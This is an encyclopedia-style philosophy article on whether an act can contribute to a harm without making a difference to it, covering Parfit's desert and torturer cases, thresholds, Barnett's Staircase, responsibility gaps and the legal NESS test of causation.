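# Contributing to a harm without making a difference to it

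## Harms that no single act seems to change

People ordinarily connect causing a harm with making a difference to it. An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been absent, better or worse without it. Most harms fit this pattern; for example, a cyclist killed by a driver who failed to brake would have lived had the driver braked. But some harms result from the acts of two or more people and would still have happened if any one of them had not acted. Climate change is a familiar example, since one car journey more or less does not seem to leave anyone better or worse off. Some philosophers and legal theorists hold that an act which changes nothing has no part in the harm. Others hold that it can still contribute, meaning that it can be part of what causes the harm whether or not it makes a difference.

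Moral philosophers often approach the problem through a thought experiment called Drops of Water. Ten thousand people are in a desert, in great pain from thirst. Ten thousand others stand at its edge, each holding a pint of water. They cannot go in, but they can pour their pints into a cart, and a driver will take it into the desert and share out the water equally. If everybody pours, each person in the desert drinks a pint and the pain goes. But one donor's pint, split ten thousand ways, gives each person only about a twentieth of a millilitre. That is a single drop, and one drop more or less makes no difference to how thirsty anyone feels. The problem is to explain why any one donor should give up her pint.

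The case comes from *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and adapts an earlier example of Jonathan Glover's. Parfit imagined a thousand wounded men and a thousand donors. A man with nothing to drink might well notice his first thousandth of a pint, so Parfit supposed that a hundred donors had already poured, which guarantees each man a tenth of a pint, and asked whether anyone could then notice a thousandth more. If somebody could, he said, the crowds could be made bigger. Julia Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) uses ten thousand donors and ten thousand wounded men.

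If the donor's reasoning is sound, it is equally sound for all ten thousand donors, and if they all act on it, the cart goes into the desert empty. What the donors do together matters enormously, even though no single donor's action seems to matter. Parfit believed that a drop does ease thirst, by an amount too small to feel. Nefsky proposes instead that a pint can help without making a difference.

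Parfit also described a harmful counterpart. At one time each of a thousand torturers had his own victim, and turned the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel any single turn, but was in severe pain by the end. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit takes it as obvious that the torturers are still acting wrongly, but it is hard to say why. One explanation he offered was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. By the time of his draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he had decided that nobody ever needs to appeal to such joint effects.

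### Two fires and one house

In the desert case, no single pint would be enough to relieve anyone. Legal theorists have spent much of their time on the opposite case, in which each act would have been enough on its own.

Suppose two people independently start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have burned it down alone. The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test neither fire was a cause, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that judges have found this result absurd, and that courts hold both people liable if both were at fault. Cases like this are called overdetermination, because there are more causes than the outcome needed and some could be removed without changing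 it.

In a case included in the open casebook H2O, a property owner sued a railway, claiming that its locomotive had started a fire that spread to the property. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin. At trial it was unclear whether the locomotive's fire, the other fires or some combination had done the damage. This raised the question of whether a railway should pay for a loss that would have happened even without its fire.

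Now change the timing. The first fire reaches the house and burns it to the ground. The second, every bit as large, sweeps over the plot ten minutes later, when there is nothing left to burn. This is pre-emption: one cause brings about the outcome before a waiting substitute, which would have done so, can act. Here the natural verdict is that the first fire destroyed the house and the second did not. Yet the but-for test gives the same answer as before, that neither did, because the house was going to burn in any case. (A defender of the test can reply that the first fire at least made the house burn sooner. That helps with this example, though not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with every example of pre-emption.)

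The two stories are a problem for anyone who identifies causes by what would have happened otherwise. In both, the house would still have burnt if either fire were taken away. But when the fires merge, both are causes, and when one comes late, only the early one is. The difference presumably lies in how the house actually came to burn. Under the NESS test, the best-known legal proposal, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together enough for the harm.

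Pre-emption is common outside arson because people are so often replaceable. Glover discussed someone who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, reasoning that somebody else would otherwise take it. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, retells the example. In Bernard Williams's version, which Nefsky discusses, a chemist called George has a rival for the job who lacks his scruples, so George might even make matters worse by declining. If George accepts, he does the research instead of his rival, just as the early fire burns the house instead of the late one, though the research would have gone ahead without him.

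A researcher who finds a way to make AI systems more capable may be in George's position if another laboratory would have found it a few months later. A developer who releases one more risky model may be closer to the donor with her pint, adding a little to a danger that many releases create together but no single release seems to change.

### Cause, reason and blame

Someone who says "it would have happened anyway" may be denying that she caused the harm, that she had any reason to act differently, or that anyone should blame her. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these denials.

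Calling an act a cause means that it was among the things that brought about the outcome. It doesn't settle whether the person who did it is to blame. If a child starts one of two merging fires by knocking over a lamp, and an arsonist starts the other, both fires are equally causes of the loss.

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act, and other considerations can outweigh it. In *Reasons for action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) defend the claim that each donor in the desert story has a reason to pour, which they note is weaker than an obligation to pour. Even this weaker claim is disputed. Nefsky points out in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that if an act will make no difference, it is hard to see any reason for doing it, let alone an obligation.

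Gunnemyr and Touborg describe two engineers at a nuclear plant who independently notice a problem and, at the same moment, each press a button that shuts the reactor down. One button would have been enough, but if neither engineer had pressed, there would have been a disaster. Intuitions conflict about whether either engineer had a reason to press, given that the other was pressing too. Gunnemyr and Touborg think both did. They argue that when people reach the best outcome, and could have acted in a way that led to a worse one, at least one of them must have had a reason to do what she did. Since the engineers are in exactly the same position, if one had a reason, both did. A sceptic can reject the principle, but she then has to accept that two people averted a nuclear disaster and neither had any reason, so far as the outcome went, to press her button.

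It also matters whether the outcome is still undecided. In Drops of Water, the relief depends on what the donors go on to do, and the puzzle is why any one of them should contribute. Nefsky contrasts this with a man who knows that a gunman is about to kill somebody whatever happens, and who wonders whether to fire at the victim at the same instant. It seems clear that he has a reason not to, but since he can't prevent the death, the reason has to concern being a cause of it. Nefsky thinks philosophers have often treated these two puzzles as one, and that a solution to one need not solve the other.

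A person is blameworthy if she deserves blame for an act or an outcome, which depends on her state of mind as well as on what she caused. According to Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), a person is blameworthy for an outcome when a poor quality of will on her part, roughly a failure to care enough about what mattered, was a cause of it. The arsonist meets that condition, but the child with the lamp, who had an accident, does not. Other accounts of blame exist, but it would be strange for one to treat the two alike because their fires were the same size.

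One of Parfit's cases pulls the answers apart rather neatly. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once and without pain. Y does it. So Y's act killed the man, and pre-empted the poison. Yet Parfit holds that Y did what he ought to have done, and that the real murderer is X, whose poison never had time to work. (X did make a difference, since without the poison Y would not have acted as he did.)

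A person can also belong to a group that together benefits others without having a reason to contribute. Suppose Parfit's cart holds only a thousand pints, and all thousand donors have poured when one more arrives with a pint of her own. If she adds it, a pint overflows down a drain. The men's relief is then overdetermined, because they would have drunk just as much if any one of the thousand and one donors had stayed at home. Parfit concludes that if she pours, she is as much a member of the group that relieves the men as any other donor, but that she has no reason to pour. She can see that the cart is full, whereas the earlier donors had no reason to expect her.

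### Thresholds and imperceptible changes

"One more makes no difference" can describe harms that come about in quite different ways. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan distinguishes what he calls triggering cases, which have a threshold, from cases of imperceptible difference.

Some harms occur only when a threshold is crossed. Suppose a village lives off a small lake, where the fish can replace what the villagers catch up to some number, but the population crashes if they catch more. Nearly every extra fish taken does no damage, but one causes the crash, and nobody knows which. Or suppose a butcher orders a crate of twenty-five chickens whenever he has sold twenty-five. Twenty-four purchases in a row have no effect on how many birds the farm raises, and the next one triggers an order for a whole crate. A customer who says that her purchase made no difference is very probably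 right, but she has a one in twenty-five chance of being wrong, and if she is wrong the difference is twenty-five chickens. Elections work the same way, except that a single vote has a smaller chance of changing the result.

Drops of Water does not seem to have a threshold. Nor does Kagan's reworking of the torture story, which has one victim, a machine with a thousand switches, and a different person at each switch. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel. With 778 switches on, the victim is in considerable pain, but it feels exactly as it did with 777. Each person does change the current, just as each donor changes the amount of water in the cart. Philosophers call this quantity the underlying dimension, to distinguish it from the pain or thirst that depends on it. If the description is right, no switch is decisive, so no one who flips a switch has a small chance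 of causing a large effect. The argument against buying chicken relies on such a chance and therefore does not apply to the torturers. Kagan believes that appearances mislead in both kinds of case, but he accepts that the imperceptible ones need a more complicated argument.

Glover had drawn a similar distinction in 1975. As Pomona College reports it, an election has an absolute threshold, a sharp boundary between one result and another, while pollution has a discrimination threshold, where each contribution is real but usually too small to measure. To show that small contributions still count, he imagined a hundred bandits descending on a village where a hundred people have a hundred baked beans each for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would much miss a single bean, yet the plates are empty, and each bandit leaves with a hundred beans, which is one villager's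 lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit does a fraction of the whole harm, not zero harm. The beans are an easier case than the drops because anyone can see that beans add up to lunches, while it is much less clear that the relief of thirst divides in the same way.

It is often hard to tell which mechanism is at work. Kagan notes that a toxin might do nothing to a body until one last molecule triggers an illness, whereas soot might darken a sky without any single particle changing how it looks to anyone. He suspects that many cases mix the two. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, also raises the possibility that where there is no sharp cutoff, there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given total is harmful. In that case, nobody could find the decisive pint, even by adding the water one pint at a time and asking the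 thirsty people after each.

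## The view that only making a difference matters

When someone says that her act changes nothing, the simplest response is to check whether she is right and excuse her if she is. On this view, an act matters to an outcome only through the difference it makes or might make. If the people in the desert will suffer just as much whether or not a donor pours in her pint, their suffering gives her no reason to pour. *The Morality of Collective Harm*, a doctoral dissertation from Berkeley, traces this reasoning to the assumption that helping to bring about an outcome requires making a difference to it. The dissertation rejects this assumption but grants that it is highly natural.

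The view is natural because people mostly act in order to change things, and an act that changes nothing seems pointless as a means. One of Parfit's examples makes the view look plainly correct. A rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. If he doesn't save J, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. If the rescuer counts saving J's life as a benefit he produces, he will go to J, and K will lose an arm needlessly. He should obviously go to K. Parfit therefore proposes that, for moral purposes, an act benefits or harms someone only if things would have gone differently for that person had the agent acted otherwise. He admits that this departs from ordinary speech, in which anyone who saves J's life has benefited J.

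The view can seem just as sensible about harms. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, considers a person who knows that everyone else is determined to cause some harm and will certainly succeed. The post argues that there is no point in her holding back when nobody else will cooperate, and that a moral theory that excuses her is not too lax, because the fault lies with the others.

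Some acts seem wrong even though each one seems to make no difference. Defenders of the view that only making a difference matters reply that people misdescribe these cases. They argue that either each act has a small effect on a great many people, and these effects add up, or a few of the acts have large effects and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Kagan believes that there is always a trigger somewhere. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of chickens for every twenty-five sold. Whether a customer affects the farm depends on how many people buy a chicken that day, not on whether she is the twenty-fifth. If exactly fifty do, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer had any one of them stayed away. If sixty-seven do, no single customer makes a difference, not even the one whose purchase prompted the second order, because the next customer would have prompted it instead. A shopper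 rarely knows the total, so she runs a small risk of causing the butcher to order a whole extra crate, and Kagan thinks this risk is enough to make buying the chicken wrong. He also accepts that if she knew exactly sixty-six other people would buy chickens that day, a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would have no objection to her buying one too (leaving aside the example she sets).

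How far this helps depends on the size of the risk. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the reply as Kagan, Parfit and others have given it. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses a version of his argument about driving. Suppose that one car journey pushes the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere past a level that brings some further flood or drought. Because so many other people burn fuel, the world would have passed that level an imperceptible moment later without the journey. The weather is chaotic, so even that tiny delay might alter a storm, but Nefsky points out that it is as likely to make the storm milder as to make it worse. She does find that a single drive could do harm if global emissions peaked just as the world reached a harmful threshold, since the world would then not have reached it without every one of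 the earlier drives. But this is very unlikely, perhaps so unlikely that the risk does not outweigh the pleasure of a Sunday drive.

Another difficulty remains even if the risk is large enough. Nefsky imagines Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies away for the weekend, and Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can emit as much as one of Lavish's and give the driver as much pleasure. If a tiny chance of disaster makes Lavish's trip wrong, it makes Green's wrong too, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict.

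### A thousand harmless steps

Kagan's reply also requires a trigger in cases that seem to have none, such as the torturers with the shared button, whom Parfit calls the Harmless Torturers. If an imperceptible turn of the switch doesn't matter morally, then a man who used a thousand such turns to put his own victim in agony in the old days never did anything wrong.

Parfit traces the trouble to two plausible claims. The first is that a pain cannot become worse, or less bad, unless the sufferer could notice the difference. The second is that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains, so if pain X is at least as bad as pain Y, and Y is at least as bad as pain Z, then X is at least as bad as Z.

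Parfit combines the claims using pints of water, but the argument also works with switches. The victim's pain after one turn is no worse than it was before, since he could not notice the change. After two turns it is no worse than after one, and so, by transitivity, no worse than at the start. Repeating this step another 998 times leads to the conclusion that his pain after a thousand turns is no worse than the mild pain he woke up with. Each step looks true, but the conclusion is false, because by then he is in severe pain. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so apparently no number of grains could.

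Parfit gives up the claim about noticing. He thinks a person can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell, just as people make other small mistakes about their experiences. Each torturer then adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, which in total is as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. On this answer, only making a difference matters, and each torturer makes a difference whenever he turns the switch.

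Even so, Parfit preferred not to rely on it, because of a further case. One morning only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would have given them. He presses his button once, which has the same effect as a five-hundred-and-first turn. If unfelt increases add up to a great wrong, this man does a great wrong on his own. Parfit was inclined to think that the man acts wrongly, but knew many people who disagreed, and thought it less controversial to appeal to what all the torturers do together.

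Kagan doubts that pain can increase imperceptibly, and argues that some of the increases must be perceptible. Suppose somebody asks the victim of his thousand-switch machine, at each setting, whether he is in pain. He answers no with no switches on and yes with all of them on, so there must be two neighbouring settings at which he answers differently, if only because he begins to hesitate. Since the victim is reporting directly how he feels, Kagan concludes that he feels different at those two settings. If so, at least one switch matters, and torture has triggers just as the butcher's orders do. The victim may miss the difference when he compares the two settings, but Kagan suggests that he might still detect it by comparing each of them with a third, such as no current at all.

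Barnett's *No Free Lunch* summarises Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan. Without the victim's answers, Kagan's argument just uses the sorites to reject the premise that no switch makes a difference. If that premise were true, a thousand switches would make no difference either, which is absurd, so some switch must make a difference. Nefsky objects that a sorites is a paradox, not a simple refutation. By the same reasoning, there would have to be a single hair whose loss makes a man bald. Some philosophers do believe in such a hair, but their theory of vagueness is disputed, and the paradox alone doesn't establish it.

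Using the victim's answers avoids this problem, since they have to change somewhere. But Nefsky questions whether they are a perfect guide to his sensations. A man who feels exactly the same with 400 switches on as with 401 might still hesitate at one setting and not at the other.

Gunnemyr finds a different gap in Kagan's argument. Even if there has to be a threshold, the victim may be unable to perceive it, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may do no harm that counts. He also doubts that comparison with a third setting is always possible. These objections leave Kagan's conclusion unproved, but they don't show that a thousand harmless switches could add up to torture.

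### The Staircase

Barnett looked for an argument that relied on neither the long chain of steps nor the sufferer's reports. He argues against the claim, which he calls No Small Improvement, that adding or removing a single drop of water cannot make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse.

Ten thousand thirsty travellers reach a staircase with ten thousand steps and a canteen on each step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to the top canteen, which holds ten thousand drops, or a full pint. One traveller stands on each step. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top and everyone else move down one step.

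If No Small Improvement is true, this move reduces the total amount of suffering. Each of the 9,999 people who move down loses one drop, so none of them suffers any more than before. The traveller who goes to the top exchanges a drop for a pint and suffers much less. But after the move there is still one traveller on every step, with the same canteens in the same places. Barnett asks the reader to imagine that the travellers are clones who feel thirst in exactly the same way, so it makes no difference who stands where. The total must then be the same as before. Since it cannot both fall and stay the same, No Small Improvement must be false.

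Whoever is now at the bottom could make the same suggestion again. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show that repeating the move turns an odd result into a contradiction. They reduce the staircase to three people and suppose, for simplicity, that two drops make a difference to a person's suffering but one drop does not. The moves then go like this:

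| | Traveller A | Traveller B | Traveller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| Outcome 2 | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
| Outcome 3 | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

From outcome 1 to outcome 2, C gains two drops while A and B lose one each, so suffering falls. From outcome 2 to outcome 3, B gains two while A and C lose one each, so suffering falls again. From outcome 3 back to outcome 1, A gains two while B and C lose one each, so suffering should fall once more. But after these three improvements, everyone is back where they started.

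The argument relies on a principle that Carlson and colleagues call Pareto: if one person suffers less and nobody else's suffering changes, the total goes down. Anyone who accepts both this principle and No Small Improvement has to deny that "contains less suffering than" is transitive. This is a serious drawback, since it means outcome 3 can contain less suffering than outcome 2, and outcome 2 less than outcome 1, without outcome 3 containing less than outcome 1.

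The same reasoning shows more generally that, given Pareto, equal suffering has to be transitive. If it were not, there could be three amounts of water such that a person suffers equally with the large amount and the middle one, and equally with the middle amount and the small one, but less with the large amount than with the small one. Putting those amounts in the table in place of three drops, two and one produces the same circle. The original Staircase proves only that there is at least one threshold, a point at which one more drop reduces suffering, somewhere between an almost empty canteen and a full one. If equal suffering is transitive, there is a threshold within every range over which a person gets any relief. If a hundred drops ease her thirst slightly, at least one of those drops makes a difference.

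A defender of No Small Improvement might reject Pareto and say that when 9,999 people each lose a drop, the group suffers more even though no member does. Carlson and colleagues take this reply seriously, pointing out that two people can together come to understand a university better even though neither understands more than before. This can happen when one of them forgets something the other still knows and learns something new to both. If suffering worked the same way, a donor could have a reason to pour in her pint because it would relieve the group, even though it would relieve no one in it.

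To rule this out, they turn to a case with only two sufferers, Dee and Ed. Suppose that a hundred drops is the smallest amount that ever affects anybody's suffering. First, Dee gets a hundred drops more and Ed gets ninety-nine fewer. Dee suffers less, Ed suffers no more, and there is nobody else who could be worse off, so there is less suffering. Then Ed gets a hundred more and Dee gets ninety-nine fewer, and there is less suffering again. After both changes, each of them has gained one drop. Since one drop is too little to affect anybody's suffering, it is close to absurd to say that the pair now suffer less than they did at the start.

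These arguments make it very hard to maintain that a drop never matters, but it is less clear what they mean for an individual donor. Barnett thinks the donor has a reason to pour because the travellers will suffer more if she doesn't. Carlson and colleagues reply that this does not follow. There must be a threshold somewhere between no water and a full pint, but her contribution may not cross one, and then everyone would suffer just as much without it. Only facts about how thirst works could show that every pint matters. So the donor is much like the shopper at the butcher's counter, who knows that some purchases make a difference but not whether hers will. If the sufferers differ in how much water it takes to relieve them, her drop may well cross a threshold for somebody, but the Staircase does not prove that it will.

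### Two factories and nobody responsible

Hidden effects and hidden triggers don't help with overdetermination, where clearly neither act makes a difference. In Parfit's example, X and Y both shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. If an act harms someone only when it makes a difference, neither X nor Y harmed him. If, in addition, the only effects that can make an act wrong are its own, neither acted wrongly. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd.

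Computer scientists who study responsibility for group decisions, including decisions that people and machines make together, have described this drawback more exactly. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov 2025) adapts an example of Joseph Halpern's in which two factories can each dump a pollutant into a river, and fifteen kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The paper counts a factory as responsible for the fish's death only if it had an option that would have saved the fish whatever the other factory did. Suppose both factories dump everything they have.

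| Factory A dumps | Factory B dumps | Responsible for the dead fish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A only |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

If each factory releases ten kilograms of poison, either could have saved the fish by holding back, so on this view both are responsible. If each releases twenty, the fish would have died even if one factory had held back, so neither is responsible. The factories escape responsibility by putting twice as much poison in the river. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap, meaning that something unacceptable has happened and no individual is responsible for it.

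Jiang and Naumov's test is stricter than the but-for test. Suppose only A dumps its twenty kilograms. The fish would have lived if A had held back, so A made a difference. But A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped too. Jiang and Naumov therefore include this case in the gap when the factories act simultaneously, whereas someone who cares only about making a difference can hold A responsible. When both factories dump, however, she reaches the same result as Jiang and Naumov.

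The gap narrows if the factories decide in turn. If B decides second and knows that A has held back, B can save the fish, and so is responsible if it dumps. But if A has already dumped, B cannot save the fish, and the gap remains. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a prisoner on death row who escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support him. If both refuse, and he later turns out to have been innocent, neither could have guaranteed his survival, whichever decided first.

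Jiang and Naumov propose to close such gaps by asking who was responsible for the gap itself. If factory A had held back, B would have been responsible for any death that followed, so A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that when everyone acts once, in a fixed order, this method always identifies somebody as responsible at some level. But it is odd to fault A for leaving nobody accountable rather than for poisoning the river.

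It is more natural to hold the factories responsible together, since the fish would have lived if neither had acted. Kagan doubts that this helps someone deciding what to do. The manager of one factory is not the group, and it is unclear whether she inherits the group's duty, or what she should do if that duty conflicts with her own.

Defenders of the view can blame bad actors rather than the theory when a conscientious person is among determined wrongdoers, but both managers may be conscientious. Suppose each cares only about results, rightly expects the other to dump, and would save a little money by dumping too. Given what the other will do, each chooses the act with the best available result, and the fish die. If each had rightly expected the other to hold back, each would have done best to hold back too, and the fish would have lived. *When is inefficacy objectionable* accepts that collective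 harm is a real problem for a moral theory when people bring it about by successfully following the theory, as these two managers do.

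## The legal test of a necessary element in a sufficient set

Each of the two factory managers can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without her factory's poison. Under the NESS test, both factories still caused the deaths, even though neither made a difference to them. Factory A dumped more than enough poison to kill the fish by itself, so A's poison and a river full of live fish together form a sufficient set of conditions for the deaths. Without A's poison, the set contains only the river full of live fish, which is not sufficient. A's poison was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and B's poison was a necessary element of another.

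The idea is much older than its name. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody perceives one event forcing another to happen, and that people call a spark the cause of a fire because they believe fires regularly follow sparks in the right conditions. John Stuart Mill added that several sets of conditions can each be enough for the same effect, even on a single occasion. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré built on both ideas in their 1959 book about causation in the law, proposing that a condition is causally relevant if it was needed to make some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

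The philosopher J. L. Mackie published much the same idea in 1965 under a different acronym. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose somebody drops a match and starts a forest fire. The match was insufficient, since a match dropped on wet leaves goes out. But it was a necessary part of a larger condition that included dry wood and oxygen, which don't catch fire by themselves. That larger condition was sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, because lightning could have started one instead.

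Richard Wright, an American law professor, gave the NESS test its modern form in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). He thought Hart and Honoré had not taken the idea far enough. As Wright explains in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), they seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient for it without any competing cause. The discharges in Warren v. Parkhurst, a 1904 New York case, fit neither description. Twenty-six mill owners each let a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a property downstream useless. No mill's discharge could have done this alone, and it seems clear that removing any one of them would not have reduced the stench. The court wrote: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Wright wanted a test that would explain this ruling.

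Wright also applies the test where one person merely gives another a reason or an opportunity to act, which Hart and Honoré had refused to do. Someone who leaves a gun where a killer will find it can therefore be among the causes of the killing. Wright thinks whether she is responsible for it is a separate question, which the test was never meant to answer.

### Seven factories and five units

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, sets the test out in a compact form. (Joseph Halpern is a computer scientist, and Wright himself has not put the test into mathematics.) An act A caused a harm B if there is a set S of conditions, with A among them, such that:

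1. every condition in S actually occurred;
2. S was sufficient for B;
3. S without A was not sufficient for B.

Wright's illustration is a simplified version of the mills. Seven factories each discharge one unit of pollution into a river, and five units are enough to poison it. No factory passes the but-for test, since the other six would have poisoned the river without it.

Factory 1 was nevertheless a cause, as we can show by grouping it with any four of the others, say factories 2, 3, 4 and 5. All five discharged their units, so the first requirement holds. Five units poison the river, so the second holds. The four units left without factory 1 do not poison it, so the third holds too. Factories 6 and 7 also polluted the river, but this doesn't matter, because one suitable set is enough. Of the twenty-one possible groups of five, fifteen include factory 1, and the same is true of every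 other factory.

The set of all seven factories would not have worked because, although it was sufficient, factory 1 was not necessary to it. An act can therefore be a cause under the NESS test even if the harm would have happened without it, as long as the act was necessary to some smaller sufficient set. Wright calls this weak necessity in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*.

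It is instructive to vary the number of factories.

| Factories discharging one unit each | River | Causes on the but-for test | Causes on the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe | None | None |
| 5 | Poisoned | All five | All five |
| 6 | Poisoned | None | All six |
| 7 | Poisoned | None | All seven |

With five factories, each one is a cause of the poisoning on both tests. If a sixth opens its valve too, none of the six is a cause on the but-for test. It is hard to believe that the first five could stop being causes because another polluter joined in.

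The first requirement, that every condition in the set actually occurred, excludes hypothetical contributions. An eighth factory with a unit of waste in its tank and the valve shut is not a cause, because its waste never reached the water. If imaginary discharges could go into the set, the factory would be a cause, since its unit together with four others would have been enough to poison the river, and four would not. The third requirement excludes conditions that did occur but were irrelevant. In Wright's example, a woman carelessly starts a fire while wearing a pink ribbon in her hair. Adding the ribbon to a set of conditions that was enough to burn the house down leaves the set sufficient, but the ribbon isn't necessary because the set is sufficient without it.

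Real polluters rarely discharge equal amounts. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges fifteen units of pollution, another discharges thirteen, and fourteen are enough to do the damage. The larger discharge passes even the but-for test, since thirteen units alone would have been harmless. The smaller one is harder to classify, because it was not enough by itself and is not needed in a set that contains all fifteen of the other defendant's units.

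Wright avoids this problem by describing the larger discharge less fully. Someone who discharged fifteen units did discharge at least one, so "at least one unit" is a condition that actually occurred. Adding the smaller discharge of thirteen units makes at least fourteen, which is enough. Without those thirteen, at least one unit is not guaranteed to be enough, so the smaller discharge was also a cause. Wright denies that this is a verbal trick, because the looser description is still true.

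Halpern thinks that whether the second defendant was a cause depends on what the first was able to do. If the first had only a switch that released fifteen units or none, no smaller discharge was possible and the second defendant was not a cause. If he had a tap that let him release any smaller amount, the second defendant was a cause. It seems odd that one polluter's part in the damage should depend on another polluter's equipment. But Wright's looser descriptions have a problem too, since they allow even a minute amount to complete some sufficient set. This is one reason critics complain that the test counts too many things as causes.

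### The steps between an act and a harm

Each of the two merging fires belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the other, so both are causes of the loss of the house. It is harder to say why a fire that arrives too late lacks a sufficient set of its own, since it is just as big and the ground is just as dry.

Wright answers that one condition for a fire to destroy a house is that it reaches the house while the house is still standing. The early fire met this condition. The late fire did not, so it was not actually sufficient, though it would have been if the early fire had never started. Reaching this verdict requires tracing the events from the start of each fire to its arrival, and from its arrival to the burning of the walls, because the start and end alone don't show which fire destroyed the house.

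Halpern believes that this answer relies on a notion of sufficiency that Wright never defined. He uses another of Wright's examples to show this. Paula poisons a cup of tea, and Victoria drinks it. Before the poison can take effect, Sharon shoots Victoria and kills her instantly. The poison did not kill Victoria, yet "Paula poisoned the tea" and "Victoria drank it" look like a sufficient set for her death, and the set is not sufficient without the poisoning.

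Wright would say that the set is incomplete, because poison kills only someone who is alive when it takes effect, and Victoria wasn't. Halpern agrees that this is the crucial fact but doesn't see how adding it to the set helps. Suppose somebody has poisoned Victoria's tea and she has drunk it. If she is alive when the poison takes effect, it kills her, and if she isn't, she is already dead. She ends up dead either way, so on the most obvious meaning of "sufficient", the poisoning and the drinking were sufficient after all.

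Halpern then suggests that the two conditions may not have been sufficient even in the simpler story where nobody shoots. Some people might be immune to the poison, so the set should include the fact that Victoria was not. There might be an antidote that works if given within five minutes, so the set should also include the fact that nobody gave it, and Halpern asks where these additions would end.

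This second complaint seems the weaker of the two. Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, had already accepted that nobody can list every condition. People know that a blow to the nose often makes it bleed, without knowing exactly how hard the blow must be or how fragile the nose. When they say that a particular blow caused a particular nosebleed, they infer that the unlisted conditions held, because no other explanation is likely. A coroner can make the same inference about the antidote.

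The first complaint is about meaning, and more facts about Victoria would not answer it. Wright eventually replied by distinguishing lawful sufficiency from causal sufficiency. Both terms appear in the subtitle of Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), and Wright thanked them for pressing him to be more explicit. A set is lawfully sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows from it by logic and the laws of nature. It is causally sufficient only if it meets all the conditions of a causal law, one that runs from cause to effect, and the effect comes about in accordance with that law. Victoria's death follows from the poisoning, since she was bound to end up dead, but it did not come about in accordance with any law of poisoning. Halpern is not satisfied, because Wright does not define a causal law either, or say when one is relevant. That is a serious fault in a theory meant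 to explain causation to someone who has no idea what it is. It matters less to a court, which generally knows how poison works and needs to decide who killed Victoria.

Halpern's own repair requires the set to be strongly sufficient, meaning that it remains sufficient whatever other facts of the case one adds to it. If one adds the fact that Victoria did not live long enough for the poison to kill her, the poisoning no longer guarantees her death, since she lives if the poison doesn't kill her and nobody shoots her. So the poisoning is not strongly sufficient, and Paula is not a cause. But the first version of this repair creates another problem, because it requires the set to guarantee the outcome against every possible background. If officials would have called off an election in bad weather, no set of votes guarantees that anybody wins. The test then implies that no vote caused the winner's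 victory, even though the weather was fine. Halpern therefore allows the person applying the test to restrict the backgrounds that count.

### Passing the test in fact and failing it in an alternative

In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), the philosopher Sander Beckers defines sufficiency one step at a time. Like Halpern, he uses models in which each event has an equation giving how it depends on others. One event directly causes another if, together with some other actual events, it is enough to determine the second event under that event's equation, and those other events are not enough without it. An event is a NESS cause of a later outcome if a chain of direct causes connects the event to the outcome.

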